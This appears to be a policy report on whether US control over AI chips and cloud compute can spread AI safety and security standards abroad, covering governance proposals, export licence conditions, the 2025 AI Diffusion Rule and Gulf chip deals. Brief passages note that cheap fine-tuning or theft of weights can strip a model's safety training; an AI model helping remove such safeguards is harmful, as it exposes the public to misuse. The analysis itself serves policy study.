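# Can access to AI chips and cloud computing be used to spread AI safety and security standards abroad?

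## The proposal to trade chip access for safety and security rules

Training and running an advanced AI model takes a lot of processing power, or compute. Developers get it by buying specialised chips or renting time on them from a cloud provider. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most powerful chips, mainly to keep them out of China. A government that controls chip sales could also approve them on the condition that buyers follow rules about how they secure, test and use AI. Researchers have published several plans of this kind since 2023. The most ambitious would let a country import advanced chips only if it had working AI safety laws of its own.

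An importer obligation is a duty that a foreign buyer, data centre or government accepts in return for compute. These obligations differ considerably in what they protect and in how much of them would remain if the supply of chips stopped.

### Why governments can control compute

The standard explanation comes from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024), which compares compute with data, algorithms and skilled people, the other ingredients of AI. A chip is a physical object, so whoever has it can keep others from using it, whereas people can copy and share a published algorithm indefinitely at almost no cost. Officials can also count chips and rate them by the operations they perform per second. Large clusters are hard to hide, partly because of the power they use. The paper calculates that a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI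 chip, draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling.

Few companies can make such chips. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics processors, which do most AI work. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured most of the world's advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, calculates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. China's Huawei also makes AI chips, but Epoch AI (2026) found no evidence of significant sales outside China and attributes all of them to Chinese customers. A buyer outside China who wants a lot of advanced compute will therefore usually have to deal with firms subject to the laws of the US or one of its allies.

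Control over chips has limits. Satellites can spot a data centre, but they don't reveal what its machines are computing. Control over a model also weakens once it has been trained, because anyone who copies its weights (the numbers it learned in training) can run it on far fewer chips than training required. Changing a model's behaviour can take even fewer. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which ten training examples and less than 20 cents were enough to undermine the safety training of a commercial model. Conditions on chip access can therefore reach organisations that train large models or serve them to millions of people, but not everyone who later alters a copy.

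### How a condition gets into an export licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, licenses chip exports from the United States. Under its regulations, a licence covers the items, uses and parties described in the exporter's application, and BIS can add conditions. The exporter holds the licence and is responsible for meeting its terms, except those that apply to someone else. Conditions can also apply to the foreign buyer, in which case the exporter must tell the buyer in writing which ones apply and, if the licence requires it, obtain a written acknowledgement.

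US law gives the government some power over that customer. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains that foreign firms that resell controlled chips remain liable under American export rules. BIS can impose civil penalties on these firms by itself, but a criminal case requires the Justice Department to secure an indictment and an extradition.

The conditions may not last long, however. A licence generally runs for four years, and BIS can revise, suspend or revoke it without notice. A 2011 amendment to BIS's *Export Administration Regulations* made clear that a foreign policy interest is sufficient reason, even without a violation. Foreign buyers who agreed to special conditions on goods are also released from them once the goods can be exported without a licence, though they remain liable for earlier violations. If the US government stopped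 requiring licences for a chip, a data centre that had promised to protect it would no longer be bound by that promise, unless another law or contract imposed the same standard.

### Diversion, theft and dangerous models

People who talk about "safety and security conditions" on chips are often running together three duties with quite different purposes.

One purpose is to prevent diversion, in which chips, or the use of them, go to a buyer or country the licence does not allow. The most obvious form is smuggling. Gomes reports that the US Justice Department broke up a network that had moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, using falsified shipping papers to hide their destination. A buyer can also divert compute without moving the chips, by renting access to a forbidden customer. Duties against diversion therefore cover where the chips are, who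 has access to them and what those people do with them. Export controls depend on someone being able to find this out after the sale, but according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the controls themselves provide no way to do so.

Another duty is weight security, the physical, cyber and personnel measures that protect model weights from theft. It matters abroad because an American developer that serves customers from a foreign data centre has to put its weights there. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) reported that no company had reached the third of the five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. At that level, a company could probably stop criminal syndicates or a disloyal employee, but stopping a capable foreign state would require a higher one.

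The remaining duty is evaluation, which means structured testing of what a model can do and how it behaves, before or after release. An evaluator might test whether a model would help someone engineer a pathogen. The duty could cover only running the test and reporting the result, or it could also include holding back a model that fails.

The supplier's government has its own reasons to require diversion controls and security for model weights, because the United States loses directly if chips leak to a rival or thieves copy an American model. Evaluation benefits anyone a dangerous model might harm, in any country, and the supplier gets only part of that benefit. But of the three requirements, only evaluation is strictly a safety standard, so a licence that contained only security duties would not be an example of spreading AI safety.

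Security and safety depend on one another. Testing a model achieves little if a thief can take it and strip out the safeguards, and refusing chips to a reckless country achieves little if its neighbours resell chips to it. There is a fair argument for getting security right first, but doing so does not guarantee that evaluation will follow.

Evaluation is also an awkward requirement for the typical importer, a data-centre operator that rents out machines and may never train a model. But an operator can refuse customers, and *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a data-centre licensing plan that relies on this. Operators above some size (the paper's example is 1,000 chips) could not sell computing power to unlicensed AI firms, and would have to report customers who train frontier models, meaning general-purpose models capable enough to endanger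 public safety.

### Four levels of compliance

Two importers can accept the same condition and end up doing very different things. Compliance depth is a measure of how far a rule reaches once somebody has agreed to it:

1. The importer has promised to follow the rule.
2. The importer follows it at the site that the licence covers.
3. The importer follows it throughout the firm, including where no licence requires it.
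4. The importer's country has made the rule law and enforces it.

A foreign operator might, for example, agree to vet every employee who can reach the machines holding model weights. At level one, the operator has only signed the agreement. At level two, it vets staff in the building that houses the American chips. At level three, it vets staff in all its buildings, because one procedure is simpler than two or because other customers have come to expect it. At level four, every operator in the country has to do the same, and a regulator penalises those that don't.

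If the licence ends, the signature becomes worthless. The firm may continue the vetting at the licensed site for a while, but nobody outside the firm can insist on it. A firm-wide habit will probably last longer, because dropping it also takes effort. The national law stays until somebody repeals it or stops enforcing it. Whether chip access spreads standards that outlast the licence therefore depends heavily on how deeply they are adopted.

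A US licence names particular firms and goods, so by itself it is aimed at level two. The US government can ask for more, such as a government-to-government assurance, in which the importer's government adds its own promise to the buyer's. A state's promise is still at level one until it changes what somebody does. Depth has to be judged separately for each duty, because a country that jails chip smugglers has reached level four on diversion but may have no rule about testing models.

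### Three plans that aim at national law

The three best-developed proposals all aim at the fourth level. They differ on who judges a country's laws, what happens to countries that fail, and what countries that pass receive.

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions rather than firms or models. It would assess separately whether a country had written the international standards into its laws and whether it could reliably enforce them. The standards would require countries to license frontier models, the firms that train them and large data centres. Member states would ban imports of products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could also restrict chip exports to those jurisdictions. Certified countries would keep access to other members' markets, and small states could have the organisation monitor their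 firms, which would spare them the expense of building an agency.

The proposal is modelled on civil aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration assesses whether a foreign country is able to oversee its airlines to international standards, and if it is not, the agency can bar all that country's airlines from flying to the United States. An airline's own good conduct doesn't exempt it, so it has a reason to press its government for better regulation. To support trade penalties in general, Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 study which found that international treaties enforced through trade or finance were the most likely to achieve their aims. But the study covered treaties that states had negotiated and joined, and conditions that a single supplier sets for its customers might be less effective.

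Trager and colleagues also suggest requiring every member to write the trade restrictions into its law as a condition of certification. International enforcement usually fails because each state would rather leave the burden of punishing an offender to another. Under this rule, punishment would be automatic, and states would have to organise to avoid it. Trager and colleagues concede that the arrangement could collapse quickly if one of a few key markets left.

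In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) puts more weight on what importers would gain. Member states would commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing its benefits, and keeping non-members from undermining either effort. An intergovernmental organisation would publish standards, which members would write into domestic law. The organisation's inspectors and other members would check compliance and, less formally, so would the intelligence and diplomatic services of the most powerful members. No single body would issue certificates. A state that persistently failed to comply could be expelled and cut off from frontier hardware and software. Members in good standing might receive subsidised use of advanced models, dedicated computing capacity, help in adapting models to local needs, or cash.

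The benefits are meant to offset the burden of regulation, but O'Keefe acknowledges the risk that a country could collect chips or model weights and then leave the agreement with them. *Seizing Global AI Regulation*, a sympathetic commentary in JOLT Digest by a Harvard law student, says it is unclear what the leading countries, above all the United States, would gain by sharing their best technology.

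Under Belfield's plan, an International AI Agency would set safeguards and check each country's regulation of frontier AI. A companion treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, would forbid members to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. Compliant states would gain the right to buy chips in bulk, and a state that failed could reform and be reassessed. The system would not cover small purchases or ordinary chips.

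Belfield would build the agreement in four phases. The first is a registry of chips, the second is audits of their chain of custody, and the third is hardware features that help to locate chips and make models harder to steal. Only in the fourth would members withhold chips from countries without certified safety regulation. There is a practical reason for this order, since nobody can enforce a chip embargo without knowing where the chips are. But the first three phases deal with chip diversion and the security of model weights, so a government that cared only about security could stop there and be satisfied.

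All of these plans also need an agreed compute threshold above which the rules apply, and the proposed thresholds differ widely. Trager and colleagues suggest, as an example, licensing models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations. A year later, Belfield described 10²⁶ as the emerging standard. Gomes notes that the EU's AI Act presumes models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations pose systemic risk.

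All three remain proposals. The US government came closest to a worldwide scheme with its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which sorted countries into three tiers. The government rescinded the rule that May, before its main obligations took effect (*Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026).

### The nuclear analogy

"Chips for Peace" echoes "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 speech offering to share civilian nuclear technology under international control. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave the idea legal form. Article III of the treaty restricts exporting nuclear material and processing equipment to states that do not comply with the agency's safeguards. Belfield copies this structure almost exactly, with advanced chips in place of uranium.

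Training a frontier model requires many advanced chips, just as building a nuclear bomb requires fissile material, and both chips and fissile material are hard to produce. Chips may even be easier to control. Belfield points out that each of the dual-use goods on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in chip production have between one and three.

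The proposal's main weakness, which O'Keefe concedes, is that chips have a far wider range of harmless and beneficial uses than highly enriched uranium. The chips that could train a dangerous model can also be used to translate documents and answer customers' questions, so their presence in a data centre doesn't show what their owner intends. Withholding them would punish a country's whole economy for a gap in its AI law. The heavier penalty might encourage compliance, but it would also be harder to justify and give importers more reason to look for another seller.

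Belfield replies that the restrictions would apply only to the most advanced chips, which make up less than 1% of high-end chips and a minute fraction of all chips. This answers the objection for phones and laptops. It is less convincing for data centres, because the same advanced chips are used there both to train models and to run them, and Sastry and colleagues estimate that most AI compute goes to running finished models for users.

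Trager and colleagues take aviation, shipping and finance as their models instead. National regulators, rather than an international body like the IAEA, would apply the standards and deal with local firms. This should ease the worries of states with leading AI laboratories about their technology spreading, and let regulators respond quickly to violations. Trager and colleagues also note that the major powers' interests largely align in aviation and nuclear power but diverge somewhat on regulating AI, which weakens both comparisons. Some powers might also use an inspectorate to learn what their rivals' most advanced firms can do. The nuclear system was also slow to build. The IAEA was founded in 1957, but Belfield notes that its model inspection agreement arrived only in the early 1970s.

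### Two European comparisons

Nobody has tried any of these plans, so evidence on whether offering access can get other countries to adopt lasting rules has to come from other fields. The closest long-running cases are from the European Union, which has made valuable access depend on the laws of many partner countries.

The first is the data adequacy decision, a finding by the European Commission, the EU's executive, that a country outside the Union protects personal data well enough for data to flow there freely. Without one, a firm generally needs special contract terms or another approved safeguard to send customer records there. The Commission looks at the country's law and at how well its authorities enforce it, so the bargain is meant to reach the fourth level of compliance, as are the three AI plans. Trager and colleagues say the EU's General Data Protection Regulation has affected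 company privacy policies and government regulation in at least 120 countries. But a company that changes its policy to keep European customers has reached level three at most. The total is also weak evidence about adequacy decisions, since a country can copy European law without seeking one.

Financial equivalence works in a similar way for banks, exchanges and other financial firms. If the Commission finds that a country's financial rules achieve the same results as the EU's, that country's firms get certain access to the EU market or relief from duplicate requirements. The Commission decides one area of finance at a time and can withdraw a decision, which makes equivalence the nearer match to a chip licence. The comparison is weakest on withdrawal, because market access ends with the decision but chips already delivered keep working. Belfield argues that this matters little because chips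 go out of date within months or a few years, so a buyer always needs the next generation. That is plausible for a company racing to train the world's best model, but a country that mainly wants to run existing models for its banks and ministries could manage with older chips for much longer.

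## What the 2025 US AI Diffusion Rule asked of foreign data centres

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), better known as the AI Diffusion Rule, is the most complete set of conditions yet written for selling AI chips abroad. Issued in January 2025, in the final days of the Biden administration, it required a US licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, but gave most buyers some way to avoid or ease that requirement. Roughly, the more security a foreign data centre agreed to, the more chips it could have.

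BIS never enforced the rule and withdrew most of it in November 2026, so we can't know from it how importers would have behaved. The text is still good evidence of what American officials wanted from them.

### Allied, embargoed and capped countries

The rule sorted buyers by where they or their ultimate parent companies were headquartered and by where the chips were going.

The allied countries were the United States and 18 others: the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Belgium, Ireland, Norway, Sweden, Denmark, Finland, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. Firms from these places could generally buy the best chips without a licence. The White House's summary of the rule described this as "no restrictions", but a buyer still had to certify that, without permission from BIS, it would not pass the chips to firms from outside the group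 or rent such firms enough compute to train a frontier model.

BIS chose the allies because their governments had taken measures to stop diversion and their industries were likely to use AI in ways that served shared national security interests. How a country regulated AI was not a criterion. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were on the list, although the other 17 are subject to the same AI Act as France and Germany.

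The embargoed countries were Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. BIS already presumed that it would refuse them advanced chips, and the rule did not change that policy.

Buyers everywhere else, including India, Brazil and Poland, faced limits on how much AI chip capacity they could buy. The rule's offer of chips in exchange for security was aimed mainly at these capped countries.

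### How many chips a buyer could get

BIS set the ceilings in total processing performance (TPP), the legal measure of a chip's computing power. An Nvidia H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so dividing a ceiling by that number gives roughly how many H100s it allows.

| Route into a capped country | Ceiling in H100s | What it took |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders | About 1,700 a year for each owner | The owner certified that it was within the limit |
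| Ordinary licence | About 50,000 for the whole country, 2025 to 2027 | The exporter applied with a firm purchase order |
| Ordinary licence, doubled cap | Up to about 100,000 for the whole country | The government gave the US security assurances |
| National validated end user | About 40,000 for each company in early 2025, rising to 320,000 in 2027 | The company met a long list of security duties |
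| Universal validated end user | A percentage of the company's own compute | The company met the same list and had its headquarters in an allied country |

Each country without special status had a cap of 790 million TPP (total processing performance), which all its buyers shared. The cap limited the total that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would license over three years. Chips that broke down or left the country no longer counted towards it. BIS would review applications with a presumption of approval until a country reached its cap, and refuse them afterwards.

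A government could raise the cap by up to 100% by assuring the United States that it would protect advanced chips in line with American security interests. According to the White House, these arrangements would align a country's export controls, technology security and clean energy efforts with those of the United States. If a customer wanted more chips than the cap allowed, the exporter could tell BIS which foreign officials to contact, so buyers had a reason and a way to push their governments into talks.

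This offer was the closest the rule came to requiring changes in national law, since a country can hardly align its export controls without changing its legislation or how officials enforce it. But the clause on doubling set no minimum for what a government had to do. A government might have received the same increase for a written commitment as for a new statute, and even a statute would have dealt with diversion and security rather than model safety.

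### Moving from the cap to validated status

A validated end user is a buyer that BIS approves in advance, so exporters can ship to it without a licence for each order. BIS opened this status to data centres in October 2024. The Diffusion Rule then split it into a national version, valid in one country, and a universal version for companies from allied countries.

Suppose a cloud company in Warsaw had wanted 100,000 H100s, or about 1.58 billion TPP, by the end of 2025. Poland's cap was half that, and all Polish buyers shared it. Even if the cap had been doubled, the company could have bought that many only if nobody else in the country used any of the allowance.

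With national validated status, the company would have had its own allowance, which didn't count against the Polish cap. The allowance started at 633 million TPP in the first quarter of 2025, or about 40,000 H100s at 15,800 TPP each. It grew by roughly 20,000 H100s a quarter to reach 100,000 at the end of that year, then by roughly 50,000 a quarter from the spring of 2026. In 2027 it was 5,064 million TPP, or about 320,000 H100s. A second validated company in Poland would have had a separate allowance of the same size.

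To get there, the Warsaw company would have had to take these steps:

1. It would apply to BIS as the owner of the chips, listing its current and potential customers and any dealings with the governments or armed forces of embargoed countries.
2. It would describe its plan for keeping Chinese equipment out of its supply chain, its export control training, and how it would verify that the chips had stayed in Poland.
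3. It would certify that it would follow the security guidelines, and obtain written assurances from any other firm whose help it needed to meet them. If another company operated the chips, that company would need validated status too.
4. Several US government departments would review the application, and BIS could add requirements that reflected the risks of the country.
5. The Polish and American governments would reach an arrangement of their own.

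The rule was inconsistent about whether the last step, a government-to-government arrangement, was required. Its security guidelines made the arrangement a condition of national status, but the section on applications provided only that the United States "may" seek assurances first. This ambiguity was serious for importers because, under the stricter reading, an importer's application could have been blocked if its own government failed to act.

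A company that failed to qualify for validated status lost nothing, since it could still use the ordinary licence route. The Bureau of Industry and Security intended access to more chips to be the incentive, and wrote in its notice that the country allocations would encourage firms to qualify. By 2027, a single validated company could have had more than six times as many chips as all the unvalidated buyers in its country combined.

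However, BIS set the national allowances about 12 months, or one generation, behind the cluster it expected developers to need for the most advanced models. Even an importer with a perfect record could not have earned access to more computing power than that.

### The 25%, 7% and 50% limits

Universal status suited large cloud companies from the United States and its allies. One authorisation covered data centres everywhere except the embargoed countries. BIS committed to deciding complete applications within 30 days, as appropriate, without adding requirements of its own. A company with this status had to notify BIS 180 days before sending chips to a new site.

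In exchange, the company had to keep at least 75% of its total AI computing power in the allied countries and could place no more than 7% in any other single country. An American company also had to keep at least half of its total in the United States. The total included the computing power owned by the company's parent companies and subsidiaries.

An American company with a million H100s could therefore have put up to 500,000 abroad. Of these, at most 250,000 could go to capped countries, with no more than 70,000 in any one of them, so the company would have needed at least four capped countries to place all 250,000. A universal company would have had to own about 4.6 million H100s to be allowed as many chips in one country under the 7% limit as a national validated company could have in 2027.

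These percentages did not vary with a company's conduct, so one with excellent security had the same limits as one that barely qualified. The White House said their purpose was to strengthen American and allied leadership "while keeping frontier training at home".

### Ties to China and to foreign armed forces

Supplement No. 10 to Part 748 of the export regulations lists the duties in 19 numbered paragraphs. Both kinds of validated company had to follow them, except for a few clauses that applied to only one kind.

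Paragraph 1 required a company to have either a track record of meeting security standards in large data centres, obeying US export law and respecting human rights, or a credible plan for doing so. Because a credible plan was enough, a new company could qualify, and so could one with a poor record.

Paragraph 2 barred ties to military and military-intelligence end users, as export law defines them. The ban covered the company's parents and subsidiaries, and its staff in their professional capacity. A joint research agreement would count as a tie.

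Under paragraph 3, the company had to follow American rules on outbound investment as if it were an American firm. It had to show that it no longer depended on advanced chips or networking equipment from companies headquartered in embargoed countries. It also had to report any joint ventures with such companies, any shares they held in it and any debts it owed them, apart from very small stakes in companies listed mainly on an allied country's stock exchange. Paragraph 13 added an ownership review modelled on the one the US government uses for its own security contractors. Reviewers would consider the company's finances, counterintelligence concerns about its managers and owners, and any history of unauthorised technology transfer.

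These were the most far-reaching duties in the supplement. They applied to the whole corporate group, which on paper is the third level of compliance, whereas the duties to protect buildings and computers applied to the validated company's data centres. A firm could therefore have had to drop a Chinese supplier throughout its business without having to improve security at its parent's other data centres.

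### Where chips, training and weights could go

Paragraph 4 prohibited transferring chips to embargoed countries, to companies headquartered there, or to people working for sanctioned parties, unless BIS gave permission. Paragraph 5 required a universal validated company to give 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries, and paragraph 6 contained the percentage limits.

Paragraphs 7 and 8 depended on a new legal category for the weights of the most advanced models. It covered models that were trained with at least 10²⁶ operations and whose developers had not published the weights. It excluded any such model that was less capable than the best model with published weights, so the category would have shrunk as open models improved. It included models that foreign developers trained on chips made with American technology.

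A validated company needed permission to train a model in this category outside the allied countries, or to rent its machines to a firm from outside those countries for that purpose. It could fine-tune one without permission if this used no more than 25% of the operations in the original training. It could also run finished models for customers, and the rule added no new restrictions on using models over the internet, even the most advanced ones.

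The rule set a stricter test for storing controlled model weights. It allowed them in an allied country, or in a capped country if a company from an allied country owned or operated the data centre and met the main security requirements. The Warsaw company could have installed 320,000 H100s but could not have stored a frontier model in a data centre that it both owned and operated.

Paragraph 9 made the company responsible for ensuring that nobody used its chips for activities banned elsewhere in export law, for the armed forces or intelligence services of embargoed countries, or for abuses such as censorship, unlawful surveillance and abusive genetic collection. A cloud operator would have struggled to guarantee this, because it often can't see what its customers are computing.

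### The three delayed security duties

Most of the rule had a compliance date of 15 May 2025. Paragraphs 14, 15 and 18, which contained most of the practical security measures, had a later compliance date of 15 January 2026.

Paragraph 14 set the baseline for a building and its systems. Data centres had to follow NIST 800-53, a US government catalogue of security controls, in a way consistent with FedRAMP High, the strictest standard for cloud services sold to American federal agencies. Nine further controls from the catalogue also applied. The company had to:

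- treat advanced model weights and proprietary training techniques as information needing the highest protection for confidentiality, integrity and availability;
- have an independent assessor attest compliance every year;
- have procedures to prevent anyone seizing the chips, and hardware and software to detect and defeat tampering;
- plan its security around an analysis of threats, vulnerabilities, probabilities and consequences;
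- meet specified parts of a US Defense Department building standard, with no windows in the server core;
- keep guards patrolling at all hours, or install a perimeter alarm system with a 15-minute response time.

The assessor had to be accredited by the FedRAMP programme and to have already certified a cloud provider at the High level. This was a sensible guard against approvals given without proper checks, but it also meant that the importing country's regulators would have had no part in the assessment and would have learned little from it that they could use after the licence ended.

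Paragraph 15, on cybersecurity specific to AI, required the company to follow all the best practices in *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, an information sheet from the US National Security Agency, along with related recommendations from the federal cybersecurity agency. The company had to log how customers used its systems, including fine-tuning tools and outside programs that connected to them.

The rule set extra requirements for controlled weights. The company had to keep them on dedicated machines that no other organisation used. It also had to examine every interface that gave direct or indirect access to them, work out how fast data needed to flow out for legitimate purposes, and block anything faster. If someone could still extract the weights within six months at that speed, the interface could offer only a narrow, carefully reviewed set of functions.

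This requirement is demanding. Copying a hypothetical model with two terabytes of weights in six months would take a steady flow of only about 127 kilobytes a second. That is far less than a home broadband connection provides, and almost any ordinary file-transfer link to the machine would exceed it.

Paragraph 18 required the company to have a plan for vetting everyone with access to the data centre or its systems. The company had to check anyone allowed in without an escort against US sanctions lists, and it was to exclude people who had worked for the government, armed forces or intelligence services of an embargoed country, or for a party on a US blacklist. Someone who had worked for an ordinary company headquartered in such a country could be hired, but only after further checks on their remaining ties. The company also had to run a programme to detect insider threats.

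The delay gave companies time to build, but it weakened the bargain at the start because an applicant needed only to certify that it would follow these paragraphs by January 2026. By the last quarter of 2025, a national validated company could have installed about 100,000 H100s based on that promise.

Two smaller security duties applied without that delay. Under paragraph 16, the company had to agree a plan with its supplier for protecting chips in transit, inspect them on arrival, and report thefts or tampering within 30 days. Paragraph 17 required verifiable procedures for wiping and disposing of old chips.

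### Reports, inspections and penalties

A validated company had to file four reports a year. Paragraph 10 required it to account every February and August for its chips at each site, including those owned by its parents and subsidiaries. The section on applications required further reports each January and July, with an inventory, the dates on which chips arrived and, for national validated companies, a list of current customers.

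Paragraph 11 required the company to monitor its own compliance, tell BIS about any requirement it had not met, keep records for five years, and cooperate with audits of its records and facilities. BIS could also demand on-site reviews.

Under paragraph 19, a company that broke the terms could lose its validated status in one country or worldwide, along with future chip allocations and licences. Paragraph 12 also let BIS revoke national status if either government ended the arrangement between them. A company could therefore have spent heavily on guards, assessors and rebuilt server halls, complied with every term, and still lost access because of a diplomatic dispute.

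### No duty to test models for danger

Neither the 19 paragraphs nor the amended section on validated end users required anyone to test a model for dangerous behaviour. The only other possible source of such a requirement was the NSA guidance that paragraph 15 made binding, but BIS adopted that guidance as a cybersecurity measure.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified the rule largely by the harm that dangerous models might do. It warned that advanced models could help non-experts make chemical and biological weapons or support powerful cyberattacks. BIS also promised large quantities of chips to buyers who met "robust security and safety standards", but the duties it set were almost entirely about security, Chinese influence and forbidden uses.

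The argument for protecting weights depended on safety measures that the supplement didn't require. BIS pointed out that leading developers typically build in safeguards against helping with weapons, and that someone who steals the weights can remove those safeguards more easily. This is a good reason to guard the weights, but guarding them doesn't address developers who never built the safeguards. The supplement also expressly exempted the intentional publication of weights.

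The US AI Safety Institute, then the government's main body for testing AI, would have worked with the Energy Department to determine which published model was the most powerful, so that BIS could tell which closed models to control. They would have compared models' capabilities on standard benchmarks, with no consequence for a model that turned out to be dangerous.

The rule controlled where frontier AI could be built but left its safety to the developers and to other laws. There is less reason to make data centres in a capped country test frontier models if nobody may train one there. BIS also hoped that releasing technology abroad in stages would give people time to understand each generation of models and develop protections. But the rule did not require frontier developers in allied countries to test their models either, and models below the 10²⁶ threshold can still do harm. BIS acknowledged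 that existing models had "shown concerning capabilities".

### Eighteen months between announcement and repeal

On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements were to take effect, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security called it "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a much simpler replacement, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. Kharon, a company that researches sanctions and trade risks, reports that the department also complained that the rule had reduced dozens of countries to "second-tier status".

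The announcement did not repeal the Diffusion Rule. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether the announcement itself counted as a rule that Congress had a right to review. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), published a year after the announcement, concluded that it did. GAO found that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect and that Commerce should have submitted its non-enforcement policy to Congress first.

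The regulations were still law, but officials had orders to ignore them. The law firm Pillsbury said companies had to make risk-based decisions about compliance. Some companies were unsure which older controls still applied. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that BIS had to clarify at the end of May 2026 that a 2023 licence requirement still covered the overseas subsidiaries of companies from embargoed countries.

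The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally ended the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule mainly about Chinese companies' use of foreign data centres. BIS stated there that the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the repeal removed most of the rule, including several licence exceptions and the legal category for model weights. The repeal kept an exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of American controls over advanced chips made abroad with US technology. Without the category for weights, the limits on frontier training and the special storage rules no longer applied to anything.

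The rule would have been an unusually large natural experiment in whether chip access can spread security standards. Researchers could have compared companies in the same country with and without validated status, or watched whether governments changed their export laws to double their caps. But the date for the three delayed duties passed while the rule was not being enforced, so nobody learned how many operators would have accepted FedRAMP-level security in exchange for 320,000 chips, what it would have cost them, or whether BIS had enough inspectors to check.

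If a data centre adopted some of these measures during those eighteen months, that would be weak evidence that access to chips can spread standards abroad. Its operator might have wanted protection against a sudden change in enforcement, or its American customers might have insisted on the same controls anyway. The rule does show that a government can write detailed obligations for importers and attach a large, measurable reward to meeting them. But the US government, which has the most control over chips, included no safety test in its nineteen paragraphs of conditions.

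## The conditions in US chip licences and deals since May 2025

After the Commerce Department stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, the US had no general list of what foreign buyers had to promise in return for advanced chips. For the next eighteen months, a buyer in Brazil or Malaysia could usually import them without a licence, and so without licence conditions. The department still required licences for exports to embargoed countries, to companies headquartered there, and to certain other countries, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). American officials set the terms for these buyers one deal or one rule at a time.

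### Microsoft and G42 in 2024

A forerunner of the Gulf deals came in April 2024, when Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42, an Abu Dhabi company that builds data centres and AI models. American officials had worried about G42's links to Chinese suppliers, and the company had been removing its Chinese equipment. Microsoft and G42 made a binding agreement, which they developed with the US and UAE governments, about how they would protect and use the technology.

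The full text of Microsoft's agreement with G42 is not public, but Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, described parts of it to Reuters that May. G42 would have to know who was using its services. If G42 broke its commitments, Microsoft could seek financial penalties through arbitration in London instead of relying on UAE courts. Smith also said Microsoft was considering a separate, restricted area inside data centres for chips and model weights. The agreement therefore dealt with both diversion and weight security.

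Microsoft's arrangement with G42 was unusual because it made a private company the enforcer. Microsoft knows far more about what happens in a partner's data centre than a government inspector could learn on a visit. But it owned a stake in G42 and had a seat on its board, so it would lose money by exposing a serious breach.

The two companies also promised to develop and deploy AI responsibly. That promise is closer to a safety obligation than any published in the later arrangements, but there is no public evidence that G42 had to test models for dangerous capabilities or withhold any that failed.

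Chips did arrive under this arrangement. Smith wrote in November 2025 that Microsoft had built up the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s, the predecessor of the H100, in the UAE under licences from the Biden administration. The Trump administration had approved the equivalent of another 60,400 that September. But these licences were for Microsoft's own operations, and an American company running its own data centre abroad is the easiest kind of importer for Washington to control.

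### The partnerships with the UAE and Saudi Arabia

President Trump visited the Gulf in May 2025, a few days after his administration abandoned the Diffusion Rule. The United States and the UAE announced an AI partnership and a planned data centre campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually draw five gigawatts of power. Reuters reported that the UAE might import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies.

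In return, the UAE made two main commitments. It would bring its national security regulations closer to those of the United States, including protections against diversion. It would also build, finance or invest in data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE.

The first commitment could change national law, which would be the deepest level of compliance. The second is a price for the chips, unrelated to how anyone runs a data centre or a model, so a country could pay it in full without adopting a single safety or security standard. It may even weaken the pressure to adopt them, because a government that has invested billions in American data centres has another argument for keeping its chips.

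Saudi Arabia signed its own AI partnership with the United States in November 2025, during its crown prince's visit to Washington. The White House said the partnership would give the kingdom American AI systems while protecting American technology from foreign influence. The crown prince also raised an earlier pledge of investment in the United States from $600 billion to almost $1 trillion, though this covered far more than AI.

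### The approvals for G42 and Humain

On 19 November 2025 the Commerce Department approved chip exports to G42 and to Humain, a Saudi AI company. According to the department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, which were among Nvidia's most powerful chips. Unlike Microsoft's licences, these approvals were for foreign companies.

The only public description of the conditions is the phrase "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The department added that BIS "is engaging with the companies regarding these requirements" and would monitor compliance. The present tense suggests officials were still working out some details when they announced the approvals. The reporting requirements are probably meant to reveal diversion. "Security" could mean guarding the chips, protecting model weights or both.

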